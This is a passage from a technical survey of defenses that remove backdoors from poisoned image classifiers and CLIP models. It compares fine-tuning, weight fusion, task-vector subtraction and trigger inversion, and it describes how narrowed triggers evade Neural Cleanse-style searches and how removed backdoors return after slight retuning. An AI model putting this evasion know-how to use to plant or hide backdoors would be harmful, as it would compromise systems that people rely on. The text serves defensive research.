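| Retraining from scratch | 50% / 0.4% | 39% / 0.7% | 31% / 0.3% | 30% / 3.2% | 20% / 2.1% |
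| Random noise | 21% / 97% | 21% / 97% | 21% / 97% | 21% / 97% | 21% / 97% |

Fine-tuning removed this backdoor just as well, so the curve's advantage was accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, its advantage was a lower ASR. With 250 images and a ResNet, both methods kept 89% accuracy, but the ASR was 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% with the curve. On CIFAR-10, also with 250 images and a ResNet, the curve left a lower ASR than fine-tuning (2.3% against 20%) but lower accuracy (77% against 83%).

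The method needs two networks with the same architecture, and most defenders have only one. Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of that network and using it as the other end of the curve. When they tried this, fine-tuning had already removed the backdoor from the copy. With 250 images, the backdoor was gone by t = 0.25 on the curve, but the network at that point was less accurate than the fine-tuned copy, so the defender could have used the copy instead.

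All of these experiments used one kind of trigger, a white block in the corner. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, tried the method on many others with 5% of the clean training data, and it failed on nearly all of them. They explain that a network and its lightly fine-tuned copy usually lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. If the backdoor works throughout the basin, it also works all along the curve. (Min and colleagues use straight paths between networks for another purpose, to diagnose incomplete removal.)

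Peng and colleagues get a more distant second network by reordering the neurons of the first. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 5, the other with 3 and 2. For an input of 1, the output is 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. Swapping the neurons changes the list of weights but not the output. Averaging the two lists gives both neurons an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3.5, which changes the output to 14. Two networks can therefore behave identically while networks with weights between theirs behave differently.

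Their method, two-stage symmetry connectivity (TSC), chooses the neuron reordering that makes the two networks' internal features differ most. It then trains a curve between them on clean images, which restores the normal task along the curve but doesn't train the backdoor back in. Accuracy still suffers, so TSC takes the network at t = 0.4, reorders its neurons to match the original again and trains a second curve back toward the original. TSC runs this process three times, with light fine-tuning between runs.

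| Dataset and attack | Poisoning rate | ASR before | Mode connectivity repair | TSC | Accuracy before and after TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 5% | 88.7% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 92.6% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 5% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 10.5% | 93.7% → 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 5% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 2.2% | 93.3% → 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 5% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 2.4% | 93.3% → 90.0% |
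| ImageNet100, BadNets | 0.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 84.3% → 80.2% |
| ImageNet100, Blended | 0.5% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

TSC remained effective against patch, overlay and sample-specific triggers and against clean-label attacks, including at low poisoning rates, where ordinary fine-tuning works less well. It lowered accuracy by three or four points on CIFAR-10 in these tests and by up to nine on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The defender must be able to rerun the network's original training procedure, but needs labels only if that procedure used them.

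### Fusing two networks without clean data

Lin and colleagues, who ranked neurons by weight change, later removed the need for clean images. They feed the backdoored network random noise with random labels and train it to maximize its error. The neurons whose weights change most are again largely the ones that would change most if the network unlearned real triggered images. Deleting them leaves the network with a low ASR but much lower accuracy, which fine-tuning can't restore without data.

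The accuracy has to come from the backdoored network instead. Lin and colleagues average the two sets of weights:

θ* = λθ̃ + (1 − λ)θ_b,

where θ_b is the backdoored network and θ̃ is the pruned one after a step called alignment. Without alignment, each deleted neuron is simply averaged with its backdoored original, so the fused network gets a weaker copy of it. Alignment fills the gaps with weights from the surviving neurons. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. Here the cost is the distance between two neurons' weights, and each position receives a share in proportion to its weight change. A position with 40% of a layer's total weight change receives 40% of what the surviving neurons send.

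The table gives accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10. "LF" is an attack whose trigger is a smooth pattern over the whole image.

| Attack | Pruned only | Plain average | Aligned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| LF | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| SSBA | 40.6% / 0.02% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

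On CIFAR-10, ASR averaged 5.8% across seven attacks, including WaNet, and accuracy fell from 92.3% to 88.6%. The method also worked on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. All seven attacks used a 10% poisoning rate, so the results don't cover the backdoors that are hardest to separate from the normal task.

The method has no requirements beyond those of fine-tuning, but a defender with no clean images can't measure accuracy, so they have to rely on the default settings, including the one for λ. In a test on BadNets, λ values between 0.4 and 0.8 worked.

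### Subtracting the backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on a task changes its weights, and researchers call that change a task vector. Adding the vector to a model gives it the skill, and subtracting the vector can remove that skill. Researchers have used subtraction to make language models produce less toxic text. Abdelraheem and colleagues treat a backdoor as another such skill.

Their method first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model θ_b on triggered images with the attacker's target label, which gives new weights θ_b+t. The change estimates the backdoor's direction, and the defender then moves the original weights the opposite way:

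τ = θ_b+t − θ_b

θ_clean = θ_b − ατ.

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then τ is 0.03 for that weight, and with α = 5 the repaired weight is 0.35. The defender chooses α with a small validation set.

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, subtraction needs examples of the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues used 2,000 examples for CLIP image classifiers and 1,500 for the full model. In the classifiers, subtraction reduced the ASR of BadNets, Blended and WaNet to below 2% on three datasets and kept about 95% to 99% of their accuracy. A vector from one dataset often worked on another dataset if the trigger was the same. One from ImageNet cut the ASR of BadNets on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, from 91.2% to 1.0%, even though the target label was different. But with Blended, the same transfer reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%.

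If the trigger is unknown, the defender has to recover a substitute. The researchers used DECREE, a trigger inversion method, to find a small pattern that makes all images look alike to the model. They checked which class the model predicted with the pattern present, then built triggered examples from the pattern and that class. The substitute stops working before the real trigger does, so they kept increasing α for about ten more steps, as long as accuracy stayed above a set limit.

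The table gives accuracy and ASR for the larger of two CLIP models. CleanCLIP is an existing defense that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean images with captions, and BadCLIP is an attack that optimizes a patch specifically for CLIP.

| Attack | Before | CleanCLIP | Subtraction, known trigger | Subtraction, recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 74.9% / 99.9% | 69.0% / 1.4% | 74.2% / 0.1% | 74.3% / 15.3% |
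| Blended | 74.8% / 99.9% | 69.3% / 0.3% | 74.3% / 0.2% | 73.7% / 1.2% |
| WaNet | 74.8% / 99.8% | 70.6% / 0.1% | 74.1% / 0.2% | 74.4% / 0% |
| BadCLIP | 74.8% / 99.97% | 70.6% / 73.6% | 72.7% / 0.1% | No result |

When the trigger was known, subtraction removed all four backdoors with little loss in performance. Against an unknown attack, the method depends on finding a substitute trigger. That search failed for BadCLIP because DECREE can't detect its backdoor, so there is no BadCLIP result for a recovered trigger. BadCLIP was also the attack that CleanCLIP handled worst.

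Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, try to avoid the search. They study model merging, in which a developer adds together the task vectors of models that different people fine-tuned from the same base. One backdoored contribution can compromise the merged model. The defender trains their own backdoor with a plain white square as the trigger, compares that model with a clean one to find the backdoor's direction, and subtracts this direction from the merged model. They reason that attacks built to survive merging exploit weaknesses of the shared base model, so their directions are similar. The evidence for this is mixed. Adding one attack's vector strengthened another attack considerably when only the patch's position differed, but less when the target class or the task differed. A defender normally knows neither the target class nor the attacker's dataset. The main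 experiments covered only patch triggers.

Zhenqian Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, doubt that direct subtraction can separate a backdoor from the weights that the normal task needs. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the two were largely separate in CLIP, but they estimated the direction to subtract from the suspect model's own trigger, or from a pattern recovered from that model. A direction obtained by training on a different trigger may include some of the weight changes that the normal task needs, and subtracting it would then reduce accuracy.

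Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues therefore add a vector instead of subtracting one. They fine-tune the base model on clean images and on altered versions that imitate the internal effect of a trigger, all with correct labels. If Δ_m is the merged model's change from the base model θ₀ and Δ_a is the change from this extra training, the repaired model is

θ₀ + (1 − α)Δ_m + αΔ_a.

With α = 0.3, for example, the model keeps 70% of the merged change, including 70% of any backdoor in it, and the new vector has to counteract the part of the backdoor that remains. The defender needs clean images for this but no triggered ones.

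## Does trigger robustness decide which method works?

Most fine-tuning, pruning and reconstruction methods don't use the trigger, but trigger inversion has to find a pattern that acts like it before unlearning can begin. Trigger inversion is therefore the removal method most likely to depend on trigger robustness, because a trigger that still works when altered gives the search more patterns to find.

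### Searching for the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the version that most later methods build on. They describe a trigger with two grids. The pattern Δ holds a color for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original pixel:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each class t that might be the attacker's target, the search solves

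min over m and Δ of ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ|m|

over the clean images x. The loss ℓ is small when the network f gives the altered images the label t. The term |m| adds up the mask, so it roughly counts the pixels that the pattern replaces, and λ is the price of each pixel.

The penalty per pixel, λ, affects which pattern the search returns. Suppose λ is 0.01. A full 16-pixel square with a loss of 0.02 has a total of 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18. A nine-pixel fragment of it with a loss of 0.05 has a lower total, 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14, so the search returns the fragment. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the pattern working on more than 99% of the clean images.

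The defender runs the search once per class. The target class should need an unusually small pattern, because the attacker has already trained a shortcut to it. Neural Cleanse scores each pattern by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all those distances, and treats any small pattern that scores above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. For example, if a road-sign classifier has seven classes whose patterns have sizes 12, 66, 70, 74, 78, 82 and 90, the median is 74 and the median distance from it is 8, so the smallest pattern scores 62/(1.4826 × 8), or about 5.2.

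Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image, and two were face-recognition networks with Trojan backdoors, whose triggers covered 7%. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. For BadNets, the search found a pattern in the same place as the real trigger, though often a little smaller. For the Trojan networks, it found patterns elsewhere in the image that worked just as well and were between 9% and 16% of the size of the real triggers.

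### Unlearning what the search found

The defender then adds the recovered pattern to some clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them. Wang and colleagues trained for one epoch, usually on 10% of the training data, with the pattern on a fifth of those images. For comparison, they repeated the training with the real trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the real trigger.

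| Network | Before | Recovered trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, BadNets | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.1% |
| Celebrity faces, BadNets | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, Trojan square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

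For BadNets, the same training without a trigger barely helped, so the recovered pattern must have made the difference. Unlearning that pattern worked nearly as well as unlearning the real trigger and lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. The Trojan results are harder to interpret because training on clean images alone removed most or all of those backdoors. Unlearning the recovered patterns also worked, even though they looked nothing like the real triggers.

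Pruning can leave a backdoor working when the recovered pattern is a poor match for the real trigger. In the network with the Trojan square, Wang and colleagues deleted the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered pattern. That pattern's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. A defender, who can measure only the first figure, might think the repair had worked.

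The search is also designed to find one small trigger. When the researchers planted nine white squares in different positions, all targeting the same class, one run found and patched only one of them. Three rounds of searching and unlearning brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. When they enlarged the square beyond 14 × 14 pixels on a 32 × 32 traffic sign image, the target class no longer stood out from the others.

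### Why a wide target is easier to find

Each pattern the search could try can be treated as a point in space. The patterns close enough to the real trigger to set off the backdoor form a region around it, and the trigger effective radius is the distance from the trigger to the nearest edge of that region.

A one-dimensional example shows why the size matters. Suppose the loss is 1 everywhere except in a valley within a distance r of the trigger, where it falls linearly to 0 at the trigger. Outside the valley the loss is flat, so the search has to start inside it or land there by luck. On a line 10 units long, the valley covers 40% of the starting points if r = 2, but only 10% if r = 0.5.

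The search can also overshoot. Each step moves the pattern by the learning rate η times the slope, or η/r. A step no longer than r can't leave the valley, so any η up to r² is safe. That limit is 4 in the wide valley but only 0.25 in the narrow one. At a learning rate of 1, each step moves the pattern half a unit in the wide valley but two units in the narrow one, which takes it out the other side.

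In *Gradient Shaping*, Rui Zhu and colleagues model the search as a series of jumps that ends once it reaches the valley. If a share q of starting points lie outside, and each step from outside has a chance p of landing inside, the chance of success after n steps is

1 − q(1 − p)ⁿ.

With q = 0.6 and p = 0.05, the search succeeds about 78% of the time in 20 steps. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.01, it succeeds about 26% of the time. (The paper prints a different formula, which contains the factor (4 − p)ⁿ. That factor grows with every step, so the result can't be a probability, but the model still supports the conclusion.)

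Real networks have thousands of input dimensions and few perfectly flat regions. Neural Cleanse also uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps, so overshooting should be less of a problem than in the example. Rui Zhu and colleagues tried three optimizers and learning rates as low as 0.0001 on a BadNets trigger they had made narrower. Even with the smallest steps, Neural Cleanse could hardly distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones, perhaps because the search rarely started near the trigger.

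### Detection and removal after narrowing

The first evidence from real networks comes from Rui Zhu and colleagues, who estimated the radius of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including BadNets, WaNet and a blended trigger. For each attack, they measured how well Neural Cleanse separated ten backdoored networks from ten clean ones. Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

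Attacks with a larger radius were easier to detect. The r² was 0.60, meaning that a straight line through the ten points accounts for 60% of the variation in the detection scores. With only ten points, the usual formula gives a wide 95% interval, from about 0.1 to 0.9. The attacks also differ in the size and shape of their triggers, which could affect detection.

Narrowing a trigger without otherwise changing it is a better test. The researchers narrowed triggers by changing the poisoned training data. When they narrowed BadNets by different amounts, Neural Cleanse's score rose with the radius. They then compared ordinary and narrowed versions of seven attacks, using Neural Cleanse and three other inversion methods, TABOR, K-arm and Pixel. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 79.9% to 54.7% with Neural Cleanse, from 84.0% to 56.1% with TABOR and from 85.3% to 60.1% with K-arm. Pixel's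 AUC fell least, from 91.8% to 80.2%.

In the main results, all 84 combinations of attack, method and dataset scored lower after narrowing. It's hard to say how precise the individual scores are. The paper describes two clean and two backdoored networks for each dataset and architecture, which would allow only scores of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% unless there were ties. The printed scores must therefore come from more networks or runs.

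Narrowing apparently didn't make the backdoors easier to find in some other way, such as by leaving a clearer mark on the weights. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, four detection methods that analyze a network's weights or activations also did worse after narrowing, with AUCs falling by 4 to 19 points.

After detecting a backdoor, the defender still has to remove it. To test removal, the researchers took 10% of the training data, added the recovered pattern to a tenth of those images and fine-tuned the network with correct labels. The table shows how many percentage points this changed the real trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10, with the ordinary version first and the narrowed version second. A larger number means a better repair.

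| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.1 / 2.2 | 97.5 / 1.5 | 94.6 / 22.5 | 96.2 / 58.6 |
| Latent (clean-label) | 79.7 / 8.9 | 66.5 / 4.7 | 58.2 / 23.5 | 83.3 / 55.6 |
| Composite | 45.1 / 3.2 | 67.2 / 3.1 | 71.4 / 32.2 | 71.2 / 52.1 |
| IMC | 42.1 / 2.9 | 62.6 / 2.7 | 67.5 / 23.1 | 69.5 / 46.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 6.2 / 2.1 | 9.5 / 1.0 | 31.5 / 2.4 | 37.0 / 16.7 |
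| DEFEAT | 6.1 / 3.1 | 8.2 / 3.5 | 35.2 / 2.5 | 31.2 / 22.3 |
| LSBA | 5.2 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 2.4 | 1.5 / 1.3 | 18.6 / 0.6 |

For BadNets, unlearning the trigger that TABOR found changed the ASR by 97.5 points before narrowing and by 1.5 points after. Narrowing removed nearly all of the benefit of Neural Cleanse and TABOR wherever they had helped much. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the final ASR after Neural Cleanse was 11.1% for the ordinary BadNets backdoor and 87.2% for the narrowed one.

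Pixel still reduced the narrowed BadNets backdoor by 58.6 points, so a narrow trigger does not defeat every search. But inversion did poorly against the attacks in the last three rows even before narrowing. Adaptive-Blend, for example, hides triggered images among the target class's features and spreads its trigger across the picture, and a search that penalizes every pixel in the trigger is likely to reject a trigger like that. The shape of the trigger and the quality of the search therefore matter as well as the radius.

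### When the search finds a natural weakness

A failed search usually still returns a pattern. With ordinary BadNets on CIFAR-10, the mask that Neural Cleanse recovered had an overlap of 0.54 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. With the narrowed version, the overlap was 0. Rui Zhu and colleagues then tested the recovered patterns on clean networks. The pattern from the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 0.05%, as expected if it depended on the planted rule, while the pattern from the narrowed one had an ASR of 88.8%.

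The second search had found a way to cause errors in networks that nobody had poisoned. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call such weaknesses natural backdoors. They examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images to a single class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the rating of 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the makeup of the training data.

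The Neural Cleanse objective does not distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Suppose a planted patch covers 16 pixels and has an objective value of 0.18, as before, while a natural pattern covers 30 pixels and has a loss of 0.03 and an objective value of 0.33. A perfect search would return the planted patch because its objective value is lower. A gradient search returns the best pattern it reaches, so it may return the natural one if it misses a narrow region of low values around the planted patch.

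Unlearning the natural pattern fixes a real weakness but can leave the backdoor unchanged. If the defender tests the repaired network with the same pattern, the ASR will be low and the repair will seem to have worked. Testing the pattern on a never-poisoned network for the same task would expose the mistake, but a defender who had such a network could use it instead of repairing the poisoned one.

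Natural weaknesses can also make a search flag classes that have no backdoor. In the network trained on YouTube faces, Neural Cleanse flagged the real target and 23 of the other 1,282 people, but unlearning the extra patterns lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Searches for planted triggers are also unreliable for finding natural ones, and existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 in Tao and colleagues' study. Tao and colleagues could remove the weaknesses by retraining the models on patterns from their own searches, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

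### Triggers that vary with the input

Searching for one fixed pattern is also poorly suited to attacks such as WaNet, which change the pixels differently in each image. Some newer methods search outside the pixels. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* looks for a shift in the classifier's internal representation, and *DISTIL* (2025) searches the internal space of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, without clean images.

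MARTINI, from *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026), uses an encoder to turn a clean image into features, a small trainable layer to change them, and a decoder to turn them back into an image. It adjusts the layer until the classifier gives the altered images the suspected target label. The defender then trains the classifier on those images with their correct labels.

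*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks* (2026), the paper's supplement, uses a square of four values x₀ to x₃ to explain why this covers more kinds of trigger. If the small layer has weights u₀ to u₃, it can reproduce a change to the first value of

(u₀ − 1)x₀ + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃.

Unlike a single fixed pattern, the change depends on the image. With u₀ = 1.2 and the other weights at 0, a value of 100 rises by 20 and a value of 50 rises by 10, much as a photo filter might brighten a picture. The search also uses four constraints to keep the new pictures close to the originals. In a test on CIFAR-10, MARTINI cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 81.4% to 1.4%, but leaving out any one of the constraints left the ASR between 32% and 43%.

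Across 14 attacks on image classifiers, MARTINI reduced the average ASR from 96.56% to 5.17%, while the best of 12 other methods reduced it to 26.56%. The 12 include ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM, feature shift tuning, Selective Amnesia, fine-pruning, ANP, RNP, mode connectivity repair and neural attention distillation, so the comparison covers all four families of removal methods. The results suggest that inversion can be competitive with the other families on difficult triggers when the search can represent the trigger.

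One of the 14 attacks uses photo filters as triggers, and the supplement gives results for 34 TrojAI networks with this kind of backdoor. The table shows how many of these networks each method repaired.

| Method | Approach | Networks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Pruning | 15 |
| ABS | Inversion guided by suspicious neurons | 15 |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 17 |
| Neural attention distillation | Rebuilding | 21 |
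| MOTH | Inversion aimed at patches, with retraining | 28 |
| MARTINI | Inversion of image-dependent triggers, with retraining | 34 |

Inversion methods took the top two places and also tied for last. ABS was designed to handle filters, but these backdoors affect only certain classes of input, and *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks* suggests that ABS failed to identify the right pair of classes. A broad category such as "inversion" is evidently a poor predictor of how well a method will do.

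MARTINI's developers ran the comparison and chose the method's settings, which weakens the evidence. When they varied four settings on another dataset, the default value of each gave the lowest ASR, 5.9%, but a defender couldn't have used the ASR to choose those defaults. The other values still left an ASR of no more than 17%, compared with 48.4% for the best alternative method.

The supplement also includes an attack trained against the defense to make its trigger hard to invert. This attack was weak even before the repair, with an ASR of only 66.2% at a 20% poisoning rate and clean accuracy of 83.1%, compared with 91.5% for a clean network. MARTINI reduced the ASR to 10.3%. Neither this test nor the list of 14 attacks includes the narrowed triggers from *Gradient Shaping*, and an attack that varies its trigger from image to image does not necessarily have a small radius. A defender therefore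 can't infer from MARTINI's success how it would do against a narrow trigger.

### Do the other methods have an advantage against narrow triggers?

Fine-tuning and pruning don't have to find the trigger, so narrowing it shouldn't hurt them in the same way. Rui Zhu and colleagues ran seven tests on defenses that don't use gradient-based inversion, including the fine-pruning test on DEFEAT described earlier. They tested each defense against an attack already known to evade it. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each defense.

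| Defense | What it does | Attack | Ordinary | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Deletes quiet neurons, then fine-tunes | DEFEAT | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Neural attention distillation | Trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy | DEFEAT | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| GangSweep | Generates triggers with a second network, then unlearns them | Adaptive-Blend | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| DeepSweep | Preprocesses the data | HaS-Net | 67.2% | 65.1% |
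| DBD | Learns features without labels to expose poisoned data | IMC | 54.2% | 63.5% |
| RAB | Adds noise to the training data | DFST | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| ABL | Removes examples that the network learns suspiciously fast | Adaptive-Blend | 91.6% | 95.2% |

Narrowing the trigger did not make it an easier target for other defenses in these seven pairings, which is what the experiment was meant to check. Most results changed little, and the larger change, with DBD, favored the attacker. For GangSweep, the ASR was similar or lower after narrowing according to the paper's text, but slightly higher on all three datasets according to its table.

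The design can't support a ranking of the seven defenses. Their ASRs come from five different attacks, so RAB's 95.3% and DBD's 54.2% may reflect the attacks used, DFST and IMC, more than the defenses. Four of the seven also work on the data or during training, so a defender who has only a finished network can't use them. As with fine-pruning, none of the tests could show whether narrowing makes a successful defense fail, as it did for Neural Cleanse with BadNets.

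DEFEAT is the only attack that was tested against inversion, pruning and distillation. The networks started with an ASR above 95%. On the ordinary version of the attack, fine-pruning lowered the ASR by 14 to 19 points, distillation by 16 to 21, and unlearning with K-arm by 35.2. After narrowing, K-arm lowered it by only 2.5 points, while fine-pruning still achieved at least 12 and distillation at least 15. Pixel's reduction shrank from 31.2 points to 22.3 but remained slightly larger than both. Narrowing can therefore change which of two methods works better, but here it did so for only one of the stronger searches, and every method left most of the backdoor working.

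The direct evidence about trigger robustness is therefore strong for inversion but limited for the other families. When experimenters narrowed the same triggers, several inversion searches failed. For fine-tuning, pruning and rebuilding, *Gradient Shaping* tests only fine-pruning and distillation against DEFEAT, which both methods had already failed to remove. A more useful test would run FT-SAM, ANP and feature shift tuning on both ordinary and narrowed BadNets backdoors, because these methods usually remove the ordinary version.

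Such a test could favor some of these methods over others, because the network has to learn a steeper boundary around a narrowed trigger. FT-SAM might do better if that boundary takes larger weights, since the method concentrates on large weights, while pruning might do worse if the boundary needs more neurons. Until someone runs the test, the main reason to use these methods against narrow triggers is that inversion fails.

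## How far must the weights move?

Fine-tuning, pruning and model reconstruction all work by changing a network's weights. Experimenters usually judge the result by the attack success rate (ASR), or how often the original trigger still activates the backdoor. A low ASR doesn't show how easily a further change to the weights could restore the backdoor, which depends on both the direction and the size of the change made by the repair.

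### Size and direction

Suppose a backdoor depends on a single direction u in the space of all the weights. It has a score and fires whenever the score is above 0. If u has length 1, a change Δ to the weights gives

new score = old score + u · Δ,

so only the part of the change that lies along u matters. The backdoored network starts with a score of 3. In the last column of the table, someone retrains the repaired network slightly and raises its score by 1.

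| Change to the weights | Size | Score after repair | Score after slight retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to u | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Against u | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Against u | 6 | −3 | −2 |

The largest weight change has no effect on the backdoor. The change of 3.5 disables it, but slight retraining reactivates it. After the change of 6, it stays disabled.

Weight distance, the length of Δ, is therefore a poor guide. A repair that moved the weights by 10 at right angles to u and 3.5 against it would have a length of about 10.6 and still end at −0.5. In a real network, Zhao and colleagues' random noise ruined accuracy but left the backdoor working. Reordering a network's neurons, as Peng and colleagues do, can also move the weights a long way without changing any output.

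Lin and colleagues measure the change per neuron, which shows where the weights moved. But they sum the absolute values of the weight changes, so the measure doesn't show whether a repair weakened or strengthened a neuron.

Two other measures compare the repaired network with the backdoored one more directly. One tests networks on a path between the two, and the other compares their internal activations. Both require the trigger, so experimenters can use them but defenders can't.

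### Retraining on a few triggered images

Min and colleagues used a retuning test to see how easily backdoors return. On CIFAR-10, they trained each repaired network for five epochs on 1,000 images. One to ten of these images carried the trigger, depending on the attack, and the rest were clean, which kept accuracy from falling.

They tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), FT-SAM, feature shift tuning (FST) and two methods new to this comparison: I-BAU, which trains the network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, and BTI-DBF, a trigger inversion method. As baselines, they also retrained networks that had never had a backdoor and networks repaired using correctly labelled images containing the true trigger. The table gives the ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 networks with a poisoning rate of 5%. Before retuning, every ASR was below 6%.

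| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Min and colleagues measured an average recovery in attack success rate of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in these tests, so someone who unknowingly retrained a network on such data would have little reason to suspect that the backdoor had returned.

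There were exceptions. For a Blended backdoor with a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR after ANP rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. In ResNet-50, a larger network, the ASR of the label-consistent backdoor returned to only 18% after FT-SAM and 24% after I-BAU. The result therefore depends on the network and the attack as well as the repair.

### The path between the backdoored and repaired networks

To explain why repair with the true trigger lasted, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, which examines the networks on a straight line between two sets of weights:

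W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

W₀ is the backdoored network and W₁ is the repaired one. At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of its values in the two networks. This line needs no training, unlike the curve in Zhao and colleagues' repair method.

In the one-direction example, a repair that ends at −0.5 has a score of 3(1 − t) − 0.5t along the line, so the backdoor fires until t reaches 0.86, close to the repaired network. If the repair ends at −3, the backdoor stops firing at t = 0.5. Moving the weights at right angles to u does not change these crossing points, so they are more informative than weight distance.

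Networks repaired with the true trigger kept a low ASR until the backdoored network's weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, the ASR had already risen by more than 20% in the half of the path nearer the backdoored network, where it was still 2% or less for true-trigger repair. Accuracy on clean images barely changed along any of these paths.

Min and colleagues conclude that backdoored and repaired networks lie in separate basins, but they found this separation by measuring errors on triggered images. On clean images they found almost no barrier, so their result need not contradict Peng and colleagues, who say that a network and its lightly fine-tuned copy usually share a basin. Errors on triggered images must rise somewhere between a network that responds to the trigger and one that does not, so the useful finding is where they rise.

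### Path-Aware Minimization

Ordinary training has little reason to push a backdoor far below the point where it stops firing, because the gradients are already small by then. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which Min and colleagues developed to address this, computes the gradient at a point closer to the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger. Each step is

d = W₀ − W

W̃ = W + ρd/‖d‖

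W ← W − η∇L(W̃),

where W is the current network, ρ is the length of the temporary move toward the backdoored network and η is the learning rate. The loss L covers clean images and images with a trigger that BTI-DBF has recovered, all with correct labels.

In the one-direction example, suppose the repair has brought the real network's score to −0.5 and ρ is 2. The temporary network has a score of 1.5, so its backdoor fires and produces errors. The resulting gradient keeps lowering the real network's score until it reaches about −2, when the backdoor no longer fires even in the temporary network.

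FT-SAM also takes its gradient at temporarily changed weights, but it doesn't aim the change at the backdoored network. Min and colleagues tested whether FT-SAM would do as well as PAM if trained on the same recovered triggers. After retuning, this combination had an ASR of 92% to 100% on all four attacks, while PAM stayed below 9%. Moving toward the backdoored network therefore made a large difference.

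Varying ρ gives further evidence that distance in this direction matters. The table shows results for a Blended backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network that started with 94.8% accuracy.

| ρ | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

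Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly changed the ASR after repair but cut the ASR after retuning by almost three quarters. Measuring ASR only after repair would therefore have shown little benefit from the larger value.

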